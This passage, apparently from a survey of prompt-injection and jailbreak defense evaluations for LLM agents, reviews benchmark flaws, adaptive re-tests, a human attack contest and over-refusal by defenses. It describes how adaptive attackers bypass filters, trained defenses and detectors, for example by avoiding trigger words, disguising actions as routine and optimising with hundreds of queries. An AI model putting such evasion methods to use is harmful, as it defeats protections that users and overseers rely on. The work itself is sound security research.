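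The second condition, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues define that quantity by what counts as a success and by the attackers' goals, resources and information. An experiment replaces these with a scoring program, a list of test cases and a few methods of attack, and each replacement can introduce errors. The definition of success must also be relevant to safety, not just precise. One could define an unsafe response as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure the frequency of such responses perfectly without learning anything about safety.

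Running more trials solves neither problem. A confidence interval accounts for variation between samples of the same kind of attack, but not for attacks of a different kind.

### A simple filter with near-perfect scores

If a very simple defense gets a perfect score on a benchmark, either the problem or the benchmark is easy. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested this with two language models placed between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes private data that a tool call doesn't need. The Sanitizer rewrites whatever a tool returns and leaves out anything that looks like an injected instruction. Both are ordinary models with a written prompt and no special training, and the Sanitizer's prompt was the same for every benchmark. The researchers call them "firewalls", a name open to the same objection as LlamaFirewall.

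The Sanitizer did better alone than with the Minimizer, which sometimes deleted information the task required. The table gives the Sanitizer's results with GPT-4o. Agent Security Bench (ASB) and InjecAgent are two other benchmarks for prompt injection. τ-bench tests agents in customer conversations, and the researchers added data theft attacks to it.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Sanitizer | Tasks completed without attack, no defense | Tasks completed without attack, Sanitizer |
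|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 3.8% | 0.0% | not measured | not measured |
| ASB | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |

The abstract describes this as "perfect security with high utility across all four public benchmarks", but the attack success rate on ASB was 16.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain that ASB counts harmless tool calls as successful attacks. That is a reason to distrust ASB's figure, but not to call the result perfect. In their main conclusion, they are more careful and treat the near-perfect scores as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy.

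A harder test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks supports that conclusion. None of the existing attacks got past the Sanitizer. Attacks without the telltale formatting succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and an attacker that knew the defense and revised its attempts over ten rounds succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. PromptArmor, another filter built on a language model, let through 75.5% in the same test. The Sanitizer is therefore useful and better than PromptArmor, but its 0% on the standard attacks poorly predicted its performance against a stronger attacker.

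### Faulty success criteria

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found two faults in AgentDojo. First, the injected text sometimes replaces information that the user's task requires, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so the agent can't pay the bill correctly even if it ignores the attacker. Second, some checks of the user's task are too strict. In one Slack task, the agent must send a colleague a summary of an article. The check requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent fails if it sends the right summary and then another message. After the researchers corrected such cases, the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

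The check for the attacker's goal can also give wrong results. In the travel task that counted against CaMeL, AgentDojo scores an attack as successful when the agent quotes hotel reviews word for word, because the quotes include the attacker's text. According to Garby and colleagues, the same check produced the only failure in 1,926 trials of TACIT, a system that checks agents' code for forbidden flows of data before running it. A defense that deleted the review would pass this check, although the user might have wanted to read it.

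All three faults make agents look worse than they are, so they can't explain a low attack success rate on AgentDojo. They do distort comparisons, because some of the apparent harm comes from the test.

A fault in ASB can make a defense look better than it is. ASB adds the attacker's tools to the set available for each step, even if the agent did not select them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended agent choose its own tools from the full list, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A defense that only removed the forced tools could therefore achieve most of that drop without resisting any injections. ASB's measure of utility is also easy to satisfy, because it checks only whether the agent called certain tools. Some models got perfect scores by calling every available tool at every step.

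### Old attacks

AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed, public text, so developers may have trained newer models to resist it. *AutoDojo* reports that the attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against an undefended agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. Any defense added to that agent will also show an attack success rate close to zero, even if the defense does nothing. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, suspect that many newer models have seen the standard attack in training, so they based their main comparison on older models.

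*AutoDojo* tested how much of the protection remains when the attack changes. A language model had six rounds to revise each injection, and it learned only how often its attempts succeeded, not which defense the agent used. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the attack success rate rose from 0.0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, a classifier that screens outside text; from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injections; and from 7.2% to 15.4% against a classifier from ProtectAI.

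The size of the change depends on the model behind the defense. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard's rate rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%. Defenses that restrict the agent's actions were more robust. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate for DRIFT, which limits the agent to constraints derived from an initial plan, rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. The rate for Progent, which controls which tools the agent may call, stayed below 8%. These rates under adaptive attack are still lower bounds. In Nasr and colleagues' re-test of twelve defenses, the attackers knew the defense and had far more resources than the attackers in these tests.

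Scores also depend on how much the user's request leaves open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies the action completely, while "do everything on my to-do list" has the agent take its actions from a document that an attacker may have edited. Against the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases with open-ended requests, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases with the two more specific kinds that *AutoDojo* distinguishes. Two benchmarks with identical attacks could therefore give the same defense different scores just because one has more open-ended requests.

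### What defenses learn from old attacks

A defense trained on example attacks may learn incidental features of them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested this with harmless text. They examined StruQ and SecAlign, two training methods that teach a model to ignore injected instructions, and several classifiers that screen inputs.

In the training data for such defenses, the attack often comes late in the prompt. The researchers therefore put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and recorded which ones the model refused. With questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the original Llama 3 model refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After StruQ training, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. Mistral refused 1.1% of the first and 89.6% of the second after SecAlign training.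 The effect was smaller in other combinations. For example, Llama 3 with SecAlign refused 34% of the second questions.

In another test, they inserted a word common in attacks, such as "override", into harmless prompts. A single such word raised the false refusal rate by up to 50%, while comparable technical words had no such effect. Accuracy on harmless questions from unfamiliar subjects also fell by up to 40%.

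These experiments measure false alarms, so they don't directly show that real attacks get through. But they suggest why a defense with a low attack success rate on old attacks may still fail against new ones. A classifier that reacts to the word "override" will stop every test attack containing it and may miss an attack that avoids it. The results for PIGuard in *AutoDojo* fit this explanation. On requests that didn't specify the action, 54.2% of *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks succeeded, because an injection could look like ordinary data rather than an instruction.

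### Near-duplicate attacks

A benchmark can contain many attacks but few distinct techniques. Suppose that 990 of a benchmark's 1,000 attacks are rewordings of one technique, and the other ten each use a different one. A defense that recognizes only the common technique will have an attack success rate of 1%, although it fails against ten of the eleven techniques. *AutoPI* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can't reveal a defense's weakness to a technique the benchmark omits, and recommends reporting coverage of techniques alongside the attack success rate.

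Duplicates also affect defenses that developers train on attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment by researchers at universities in Canada, China and Sweden. They ran two published tools that search for working injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both copies with three attacks not used in training.

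The larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defense. In its worst test, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks failed on 11. The researchers think this is partly because the tools keep reusing a trick that works. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording. RL-Hammer's designers found that their tool could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

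The evidence for this explanation is limited. The difference between 19 and 11 out of 40 is not significant at the usual 5% level if the two results are treated as independent samples, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. Simple attacks had already worked on all 40 tasks. The researchers were also presenting their own tool, which rewards new techniques. However, *AutoPI* cites an experiment that also supports this explanation, in which training on generated attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. A claim that a defense withstood thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the authors also report how many techniques those attacks represent.

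### Broken agents

Defense papers report utility to expose agents that are safe only because they do nothing, but utility scores depend on the tasks in the benchmark. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. For most of the others, such as paying a bill in a named file, the agent can plan every step in advance. AgentDojo also rarely includes harmless instructions in outside text, such as a shop's request to log in before checkout. A defense can therefore make the agent follow a fixed plan and ignore every outside instruction while losing little utility on the benchmark.

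They built AgentDyn to remove both shortcuts. Its 60 user tasks involve shopping, managing software projects on GitHub, and everyday errands. Each one requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Pairing the tasks with the attackers' goals gives 560 test cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. The attack is AgentDojo's standard one. The table shows results for agents running GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, a separate model that Meta trained to ignore injected instructions.

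| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
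| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL has the lowest attack success rate but completes no tasks, because it fixes its program before reading any outside text. ProtectAI and PIGuard block helpful instructions along with malicious ones. If a paper reported only the last column, these three would look like some of the strongest defenses. Meta SecAlign's attack success rate is 9.0% here, more than four times its 1.9% on AgentDojo. It also completed a smaller share of tasks under attack, 53.4% compared with about 80% on AgentDojo, although 53.4% is close to the figure for the undefended GPT-4o agent.

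AgentDyn is a demanding test, and defenses that do poorly on it can still be useful. Every task in it requires replanning, while hardly any task in AgentDojo does, and a real workload probably falls in between. CaMeL's score of zero follows almost directly from this choice of tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so that runs would not stop halfway, but asking is a reasonable safeguard that some deployed agents would have. They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models and that the benchmark mainly tests utility.

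Defenses can reduce task completion even on AgentDojo's easier tasks. *AutoDojo* reports that PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by a quarter to a half on every model, and that DRIFT cut it from 70.2% to 45.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. On τ-bench, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that an injection detector cut attack success from 56.1% to 0.0%, but also cut task completion from 51.7% to 6.9%.

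### Credit for the model's own refusals

Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests. If a guardrail (a classifier that screens requests before they reach the model) is added to such a model, some refusals come from the guardrail and others from the model, but the attack success rate combines them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two in tests with jailbreaks. When a guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never sees the request. The researchers could therefore count the guardrail's blocks by looking for that message and count the model's own refusals among the remaining responses. The guardrail's share of the refusals is

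$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{guardrail blocks}}{\text{guardrail blocks}+\text{model refusals}}.$$

They tested WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, with two open models and 100 harmful requests in each condition.

- When the attacker sent the request as an image, WildGuard blocked nothing, so every refusal came from the model and the share was 0%.
- When the attacker disguised the request in text and WildGuard read that text, it blocked 28 to 30 requests and the models refused another 34 to 44. The share was 41% to 45%.
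- When the evaluators let WildGuard read the original request behind the disguise, it blocked 98 and the models refused about one more. The share was 99%.

No deployed guardrail would see the original request in the last condition, because the attacker never sends it. Yet all three conditions would be labeled the same way in an ordinary results table. Zhang and colleagues found that some evaluation programs store the original and disguised requests side by side, or have only one field for both, which makes it easy to give a defense the wrong one by accident. They did not find a published result inflated for this reason.

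The share of requests a guardrail blocks doesn't measure how much it helps, because the model might have refused some of them anyway. Measuring that requires comparing the same model with and without the guardrail. In that comparison, WildGuard lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points when it read what the attacker sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the original request. WildGuard did help, but the unrealistic test using the original request overstated its protection by a factor of three to six. A low attack success rate can also come from refusing too many harmless requests. On Google's Gemini models, the defended configuration with the best safety score refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests comparable to the harmful ones.

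*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) proposes a similar separation for agents. It sorts each attack into one of four outcomes: the model refuses, the model begins to comply and then stops, the model complies but the surrounding software blocks the action, or the attack succeeds. Only the last counts toward the attack success rate, so developers can't tell from that rate whether the model or the software stopped the other attacks.

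The banking tests by Garby and colleagues raise the same issue, because only 47 of the 144 pairs of task and attack could show whether enforcing rules on data adds protection. Without the "endorse" instruction, which lets a plan treat outside data as trusted, their agent resisted all 141 attacks on those pairs (three runs per pair). Because repeated runs of a pair are not independent, they calculated the confidence interval from the 47 pairs, which gave a range of 92.4% to 100%.

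### Selective benchmarking

Even without a fault in any single test, authors can get a misleading result by running many tests and reporting the favorable ones. Suppose a defense does nothing. A team tests it in ten independent settings and calls a gain "significant" if a gain that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The probability of no false gain in one setting is 0.95, so the probability of at least one in ten settings is

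$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

If the team reports only the setting with the gain, every number in the paper can be accurate, but readers will think the result had a 5% chance of occurring when it had a 40% chance. A common version of the 5% test covers changes in either direction, which leaves a 2.5% chance of a false gain in each setting and about a 22% chance of at least one in ten settings. A team that reports how many settings it tried can correct for the number by requiring a 0.5% level in each of the ten, which returns the chance of any false gain to about 5%.

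Ten settings is a low number for a defense paper. A team with three models, four sets of attacks, three baselines and three metrics can make 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 comparisons. If the defense is no better than any baseline, an average of about five of them (108 × 0.05 = 5.4) will still show a significant gain at the 0.05 level. The formula above does not apply here because the comparisons are not independent, since several metrics may come from the same runs, but the average is still 5.4.

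Published results show how much each of these choices can matter:

- *Model.* On AgentDyn, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 11.9% to 3.8% with Claude Sonnet 3.5, but the rate rose from 11.9% to 14.9% with Llama 3.3.
- *Attack set.* In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, repeating the user's request cut the rate from 57.7% to 27.8% on AgentDojo and left it almost unchanged on ASB, at 69.1% against 68.8%.
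- *Baseline.* In the same AgentDojo tests, Spotlighting let through 41.7% of attacks and a filter that limits the available tools let through 6.8%. A new defense that lets through 20% would look strong beside Spotlighting and weak beside the filter.
- *Metric.* On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, adding PromptGuard 2 raised the share of tasks completed without an attack from 53.3% to 60.0%, but lowered it from 55.5% to 20.8% under attack.

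Some of these differences are probably not due to chance. In those cases, a stricter significance test would not help. Readers need results from other settings, because a defense can work well in one setting and fail in most others.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many defenses that first appeared effective had limited robustness when tested on more diverse datasets and attacks. Selective benchmarking would produce this pattern, but so would honest testing in a single setting, and none of these studies measures how often teams choose their settings after seeing the results. Authors can rule out such selection by registering their predictions before they collect the data. Zhang and colleagues did so for part of their study. They reported that their predictions about the guardrail's share held in 20 new conditions, and that their prediction about which part of a defense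 benefits from seeing the original request was wrong.

### The case for fixed benchmarks

A supporter of fixed benchmarks can accept all of this and reply that the fault lies in how people read the scores. Fixed benchmarks are inexpensive to run, anyone can repeat them, and they are good at exposing weak defenses. If 41.7% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeed against Spotlighting, we can conclude without testing an adaptive attacker that it gives that agent limited protection. The worst-case attack success rate is at least as high as the rate on a fixed benchmark, so a high score is strong evidence against a defense. A low score is only weak evidence that the defense works, because other attacks may succeed more often.

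Adaptive tests have problems that fixed ones avoid. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that earlier adaptive attacks are hard to compare because few have reproducible implementations. In *AutoDojo*, the adaptive attack sometimes succeeded less often than the standard fixed attack, especially against weak defenses, because the researchers required each new injection to differ from the ones it started from. A real attacker could use whichever works better, so a thorough evaluation needs both.

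The reply is convincing for old attacks and small attempt budgets, which a careful reader can allow for if the paper describes them. It is less convincing for errors in the benchmark itself. Even a reader who knows that a low score is weak evidence can't tell from the score that a quoted hotel review counted as an attack, or that ASB supplied the attacker's tools. A static benchmark is also no longer useful for ranking defenses once several of them score zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say AgentDojo was important in starting research on prompt injection in agents, and they recommend keeping a corrected version with stronger attacks. They advise against using InjecAgent or ASB in future evaluations.

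## Re-tests with adaptive attackers: how often published results hold

Attacking a defense with knowledge of how it works tests it more directly than a fixed benchmark does. Such re-tests have overturned most of the published results they examined, but they cover few defenses, and those defenses are not a random sample.

### Image classifiers

Re-testing has a long history in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misread them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner adapted their attacks to published defenses for image classifiers. According to *AutoDojo*, many defenses with high reported robustness against fixed attacks then broke. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses whose designers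 had already run adaptive evaluations. Readers therefore learn little from the statement "we tested adaptive attacks" unless they know how hard the authors tried.

By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes one that a leading security conference had just accepted. The paper claimed over 60% accuracy on images of handwritten digits when an attacker could change the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). No classifier can achieve this. Every brightness *x* on that scale satisfies

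$$|x-0.5|\le 0.5,$$

so the attacker may turn any image into the same plain gray square. A classifier can do no better than guess which of the ten digits a gray square used to be, which limits its accuracy to about 10%.

Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The defense's designers replied that the released code was incomplete and added a component that the paper had not described. Carlini broke the new version, and then a third one, with one-line changes. By his account, the designers left the component out of the paper because space was short and it was not fundamental to the method. He argues that if the defense fails without it, the paper should have described it.

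### Twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection

Nasr and colleagues brought this practice to language models in October 2025, in a paper that later appeared at USENIX Security 2026. They chose twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, in four families:

- *Prompting.* Spotlighting marks outside text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds an optimized instruction against jailbreaks.
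- *Training.* Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- *Filtering.* ProtectAI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate detector to screen text.
- *Secret knowledge.* DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the outside text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls.

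The re-tests left out CaMeL and other defenses that fix a plan before reading outside text. In most of the test cases, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. The results therefore apply only to in-band defenses.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defense could be broken, regardless of the effort required. For each defense, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. They tested eight of the twelve defenses on 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and workspace settings. An automated attacker could query the defended agent up to 800 times per case and saw what the agent did. Against filters, it also saw the detector's confidence score. The researchers checked by hand that the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring program.

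The table gives the AgentDojo results. The agent runs Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the last two rows. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training, so the undefended Llama model is its baseline. The last column gives the median number of queries before the attacker's first success, excluding cases where the attacker never succeeded.

| Defense | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries |
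|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

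The Meta SecAlign paper reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, compared with 96% for the adaptive attacks in this re-test. The attacker's success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of MELON's design.

The other four defenses did no better. Attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. DataSentinel reported that its detector missed almost no attacks. In the re-test, the attacker bypassed it every time and got the model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

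The two attack columns aren't directly comparable, because the fixed attack gets one attempt per case and the adaptive attacker gets up to 800. Even with no defense, the rate rises from 30% to 100%, so most of the increase in each row comes from the stronger attacker. A defense's effect is easier to see within the adaptive column. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the rate by 1 percentage point. PIGuard lowered it by 29 points but also cut the share of tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

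Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures may not be comparable across the twelve defenses, because they followed each defense's own test procedure and so used different benchmarks. They wanted to show that current evaluations are misleading, not to rank defenses. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about the wider literature, where reported reductions in attack success depend on the attacks, models, judges and budgets used.

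The results also depend on the agent's model. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defense, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 75% of cases. Spotlighting reduced that rate to 47% and PIGuard to 49%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses make a model no more robust, but Spotlighting's result on GPT-5 Mini is an exception. They expect that a larger attack budget would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini too.

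### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an AgentDojo agent to read and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organizers disguised the models' names and did not say whether a defense was active. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

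In the 29 cases that both people and the automated attacker tried, at least one person succeeded every time, and the automated attacker succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them tried each case and the automated attacker had one run. Three participants tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attacker.

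Most individual submissions failed. On one workspace task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. But on a Slack task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without a defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the higher rate with PromptGuard probably reflects who took part and how often they submitted the same kind of text. Nasr and colleagues say that participants beat every challenge, although the published success rate for five challenges is 0.0%. Rounding could explain this, as could the contest's stricter scoring, which required the agent to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's.

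### Prompt injection defenses on more varied tasks

A defense can also look strong because its designers tested only one attacker goal. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that the designers of StruQ and SecAlign had mainly used a single injected request, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. The paper re-tested both defenses with requests drawn from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, and with exam questions.

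The table gives the results for automatically optimized attacks. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model performed the attacker's task. Unlike the existing attack, the adaptive attack was tailored to the defense. In each pair, the first figure is for the language tasks and the second for the exam questions.

| Defense | Designers' result | Re-test, existing attack | Re-test, adaptive attack |
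|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.80 and 0.88 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.00 | 0.24 and 0.72 | 0.46 and 0.88 |

Much of the gap appeared before anyone adapted the attack, so the narrow choice of requests had hidden it. The samples are small, with 50 cases for the language tasks and 25 for the exam questions, because these attacks take a lot of computing. A score of 0.88 on 25 questions means 22 successes, which is compatible with a true rate between about 70% and 96%. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference from the original figures.

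Both defenses helped against a simpler, handwritten attack. Its score on language tasks fell from 0.52 with no defense to 0.03 with StruQ and 0.06 with SecAlign. A version of the attack tailored to SecAlign scored 0.04, less than the original's 0.06. Adapting an attack can weaken it, so a defense may survive an adaptive attack only because that attack was poor.

Jia and colleagues also tested Instruction Hierarchy, which trains a model to rank the sources of its instructions. OpenAI had used this method in GPT-4o mini, and the handwritten attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 against that model. No version of GPT-4o mini without the training was available for comparison, so these scores show that the model is vulnerable but not how much the method helps.

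For detectors, the problem was partly the choice of metric. Some designers had reported only AUC, which measures, from 0 to 1, how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless text. A perfect ranking doesn't help if the alarm threshold is in the wrong place. Attention Tracker, which looks for signs of injection inside the model, had an AUC of 1.00 on the exam questions but missed 69% of the attacks, and it missed all of them once they were adaptive. PromptGuard missed none of the handwritten attacks on the language tasks, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless texts.

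### JBShield

JBShield detects jailbreaks by looking for two patterns in a model's internal activity, one associated with harmful requests and the other with jailbreaks. The original paper reports a 0% attack success rate in an adaptive evaluation on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) could not repeat that evaluation because the original paper didn't describe the attack in enough detail and no code was available. They built their own attacks on the same model, with full access to its internals and to the defense.

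The testers' first adaptive attack on JBShield succeeded in at most 6.1% of cases. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that JBShield withstood an adaptive attacker. A later attack succeeded in 53.4% of cases against the detector and up to 30.7% against the full system, which also alters the model's internal activity when it detects a warning sign. The 53.4% figure covers only the 88 requests for which the attack program produced a candidate, and the rate across all 100 harmful requests was 47%.

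Derya and Sunar then propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. Their own strongest attack on it succeeded in 7% of cases and needed 13 times as much computation. Like the evidence JBShield's designers had, this is a low success rate from an adaptive test by the people who built the defense. The new test is better documented, but the defense still needs an outside test.

### Progent and other out-of-band defenses

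Progent gives an agent rules about which tools it may call and with what arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against them. Its designers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. They also attacked one part of it, the language model that writes and updates the rules, and reported attack success rates between roughly 0.5% and 4.2%.

In June 2026, researchers at the company LaunchSafe repeated this kind of test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and published the results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They wrote an attack meant to persuade the rule-writing model that a malicious action was a normal part of the task. The table shows average attack success rates over three runs.

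| Setting | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held in this test. The workspace results can't show any protection, because the undefended agent ignored every injection there. Without workspace, Progent still cut the average attack success rate from 38.7% to 6.4% under the standard attack and 4.0% under the adaptive one.

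The test was small, with eight user tasks per setting, one model and one handwritten attack. The attack may also have been weak. The LaunchSafe researchers suspect that disguising the action as routine made the agent less likely to carry it out. They did not try automatically optimized attacks, or attacks that reach the goal using only permitted actions. The results varied little across three runs, but all three used the same tasks, so they don't show how Progent would do on others. The protection also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

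LaunchSafe builds security tools on the same kind of defense, so it benefits from a good result. The researchers disclose this connection and write that robustness against a serious, optimized attacker remains unproven.

Later evidence is mostly favorable but thin. Defenses that restrict an agent's actions also held up best under *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks, though agents often completed fewer tasks with them. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) presents a defense with a proof and reports that none of 12 adaptive attempts got an action authorized. Without the proof, twelve failed attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%, and the defense's designers ran the test themselves.

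*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports a less favorable result. The researchers fitted simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent to agents that run shell commands, and neither measurably improved security. Their version of CaMeL kept its rules about data but not its interpreter or second model, and they limit the conclusion to their own adaptations. Still, the result suggests that copying the principle of an out-of-band defense without the rest of its design may not improve security.

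### Which defenses get re-tested

Between them, Nasr and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and Derya and Sunar re-tested sixteen in-band defenses, and attackers got past all of them in a large share of cases. These results don't show that every published in-band defense fails, because the researchers picked well-known defenses, varied ones, or ones in which they had already seen a weakness. Researchers also have less to publish when they fail to break a defense.

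But the sixteen use several quite different mechanisms and include some of the most prominent defenses. If robust in-band defenses were common, a selection like this would probably include at least one. The sample provides almost no evidence about out-of-band defenses, which these three studies did not test.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) is a partial counterexample. It tested seven jailbreak safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected model. With no safeguards active, an attacker who knew the defenses succeeded in 74% of cases. Five safeguards made no clear difference, and a sixth reduced the rate to 65%. The seventh, a separate language model that judges requests and answers, reduced it to 3%. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the budget, still got past that model 19% of the time. An in-band defense can therefore remove most of the risk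 from one informed attacker but much less of the risk from another.

### The attacker's budget

Designers can object, with some justification, that no real attacker has 800 attempts, a detector's confidence score and a laboratory's computers. Derya and Sunar's attacker needs the model's internal values, which nobody outside the company has if the model is closed. An attacker who plants text on a web page usually can't watch the agent's reasoning the way the contest participants could.

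The attacks needed fewer queries than their budgets suggest. Against the defenses in the AgentDojo table, the median successful attack took between 14 and 46 queries, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. An attacker can make that many attempts on a private copy of a published defense before sending one email. *AutoDojo* also raised attack success against several filters with a much smaller budget.

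The expertise needed to attack defenses is also becoming easier to obtain. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used AI coding assistants to read the code of DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT and write attacks against them, raising attack success rates by up to 50–60%. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an earlier test of defenses for image classifiers, the best group of AI agents broke 87% of the exercise-style defenses but only 37% of the real ones. Agents have improved a lot since then, so that gap may have narrowed.

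In some settings the defender can't limit the attacker's budget. When a company releases a model's weights, an attacker can keep training the model until its safeguards wear off. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) points out that researchers usually test defenses against a fixed amount of such training, although an attacker can train for longer.

A threat model can reasonably limit the attacker's resources if the paper states the limit. Readers can check a claim such as "resists an attacker with 20 queries and no view of the agent's output" and compare it with their own situation. If the paper stated no limit, the defense's designers can't fairly object afterward that the re-testers used too many resources.

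### The re-testers' interests

*The Attacker Moves Second* does not test CaMeL, which five of its fourteen authors helped design. The reason for the omission is sound, but it meant that they tested mostly other people's defenses. Jia and colleagues' evaluation has six authors, including all five designers of DataSentinel, and its case studies do not include DataSentinel. Nasr and colleagues broke DataSentinel five months later. Derya and Sunar broke JBShield in the paper that introduces their alternative.

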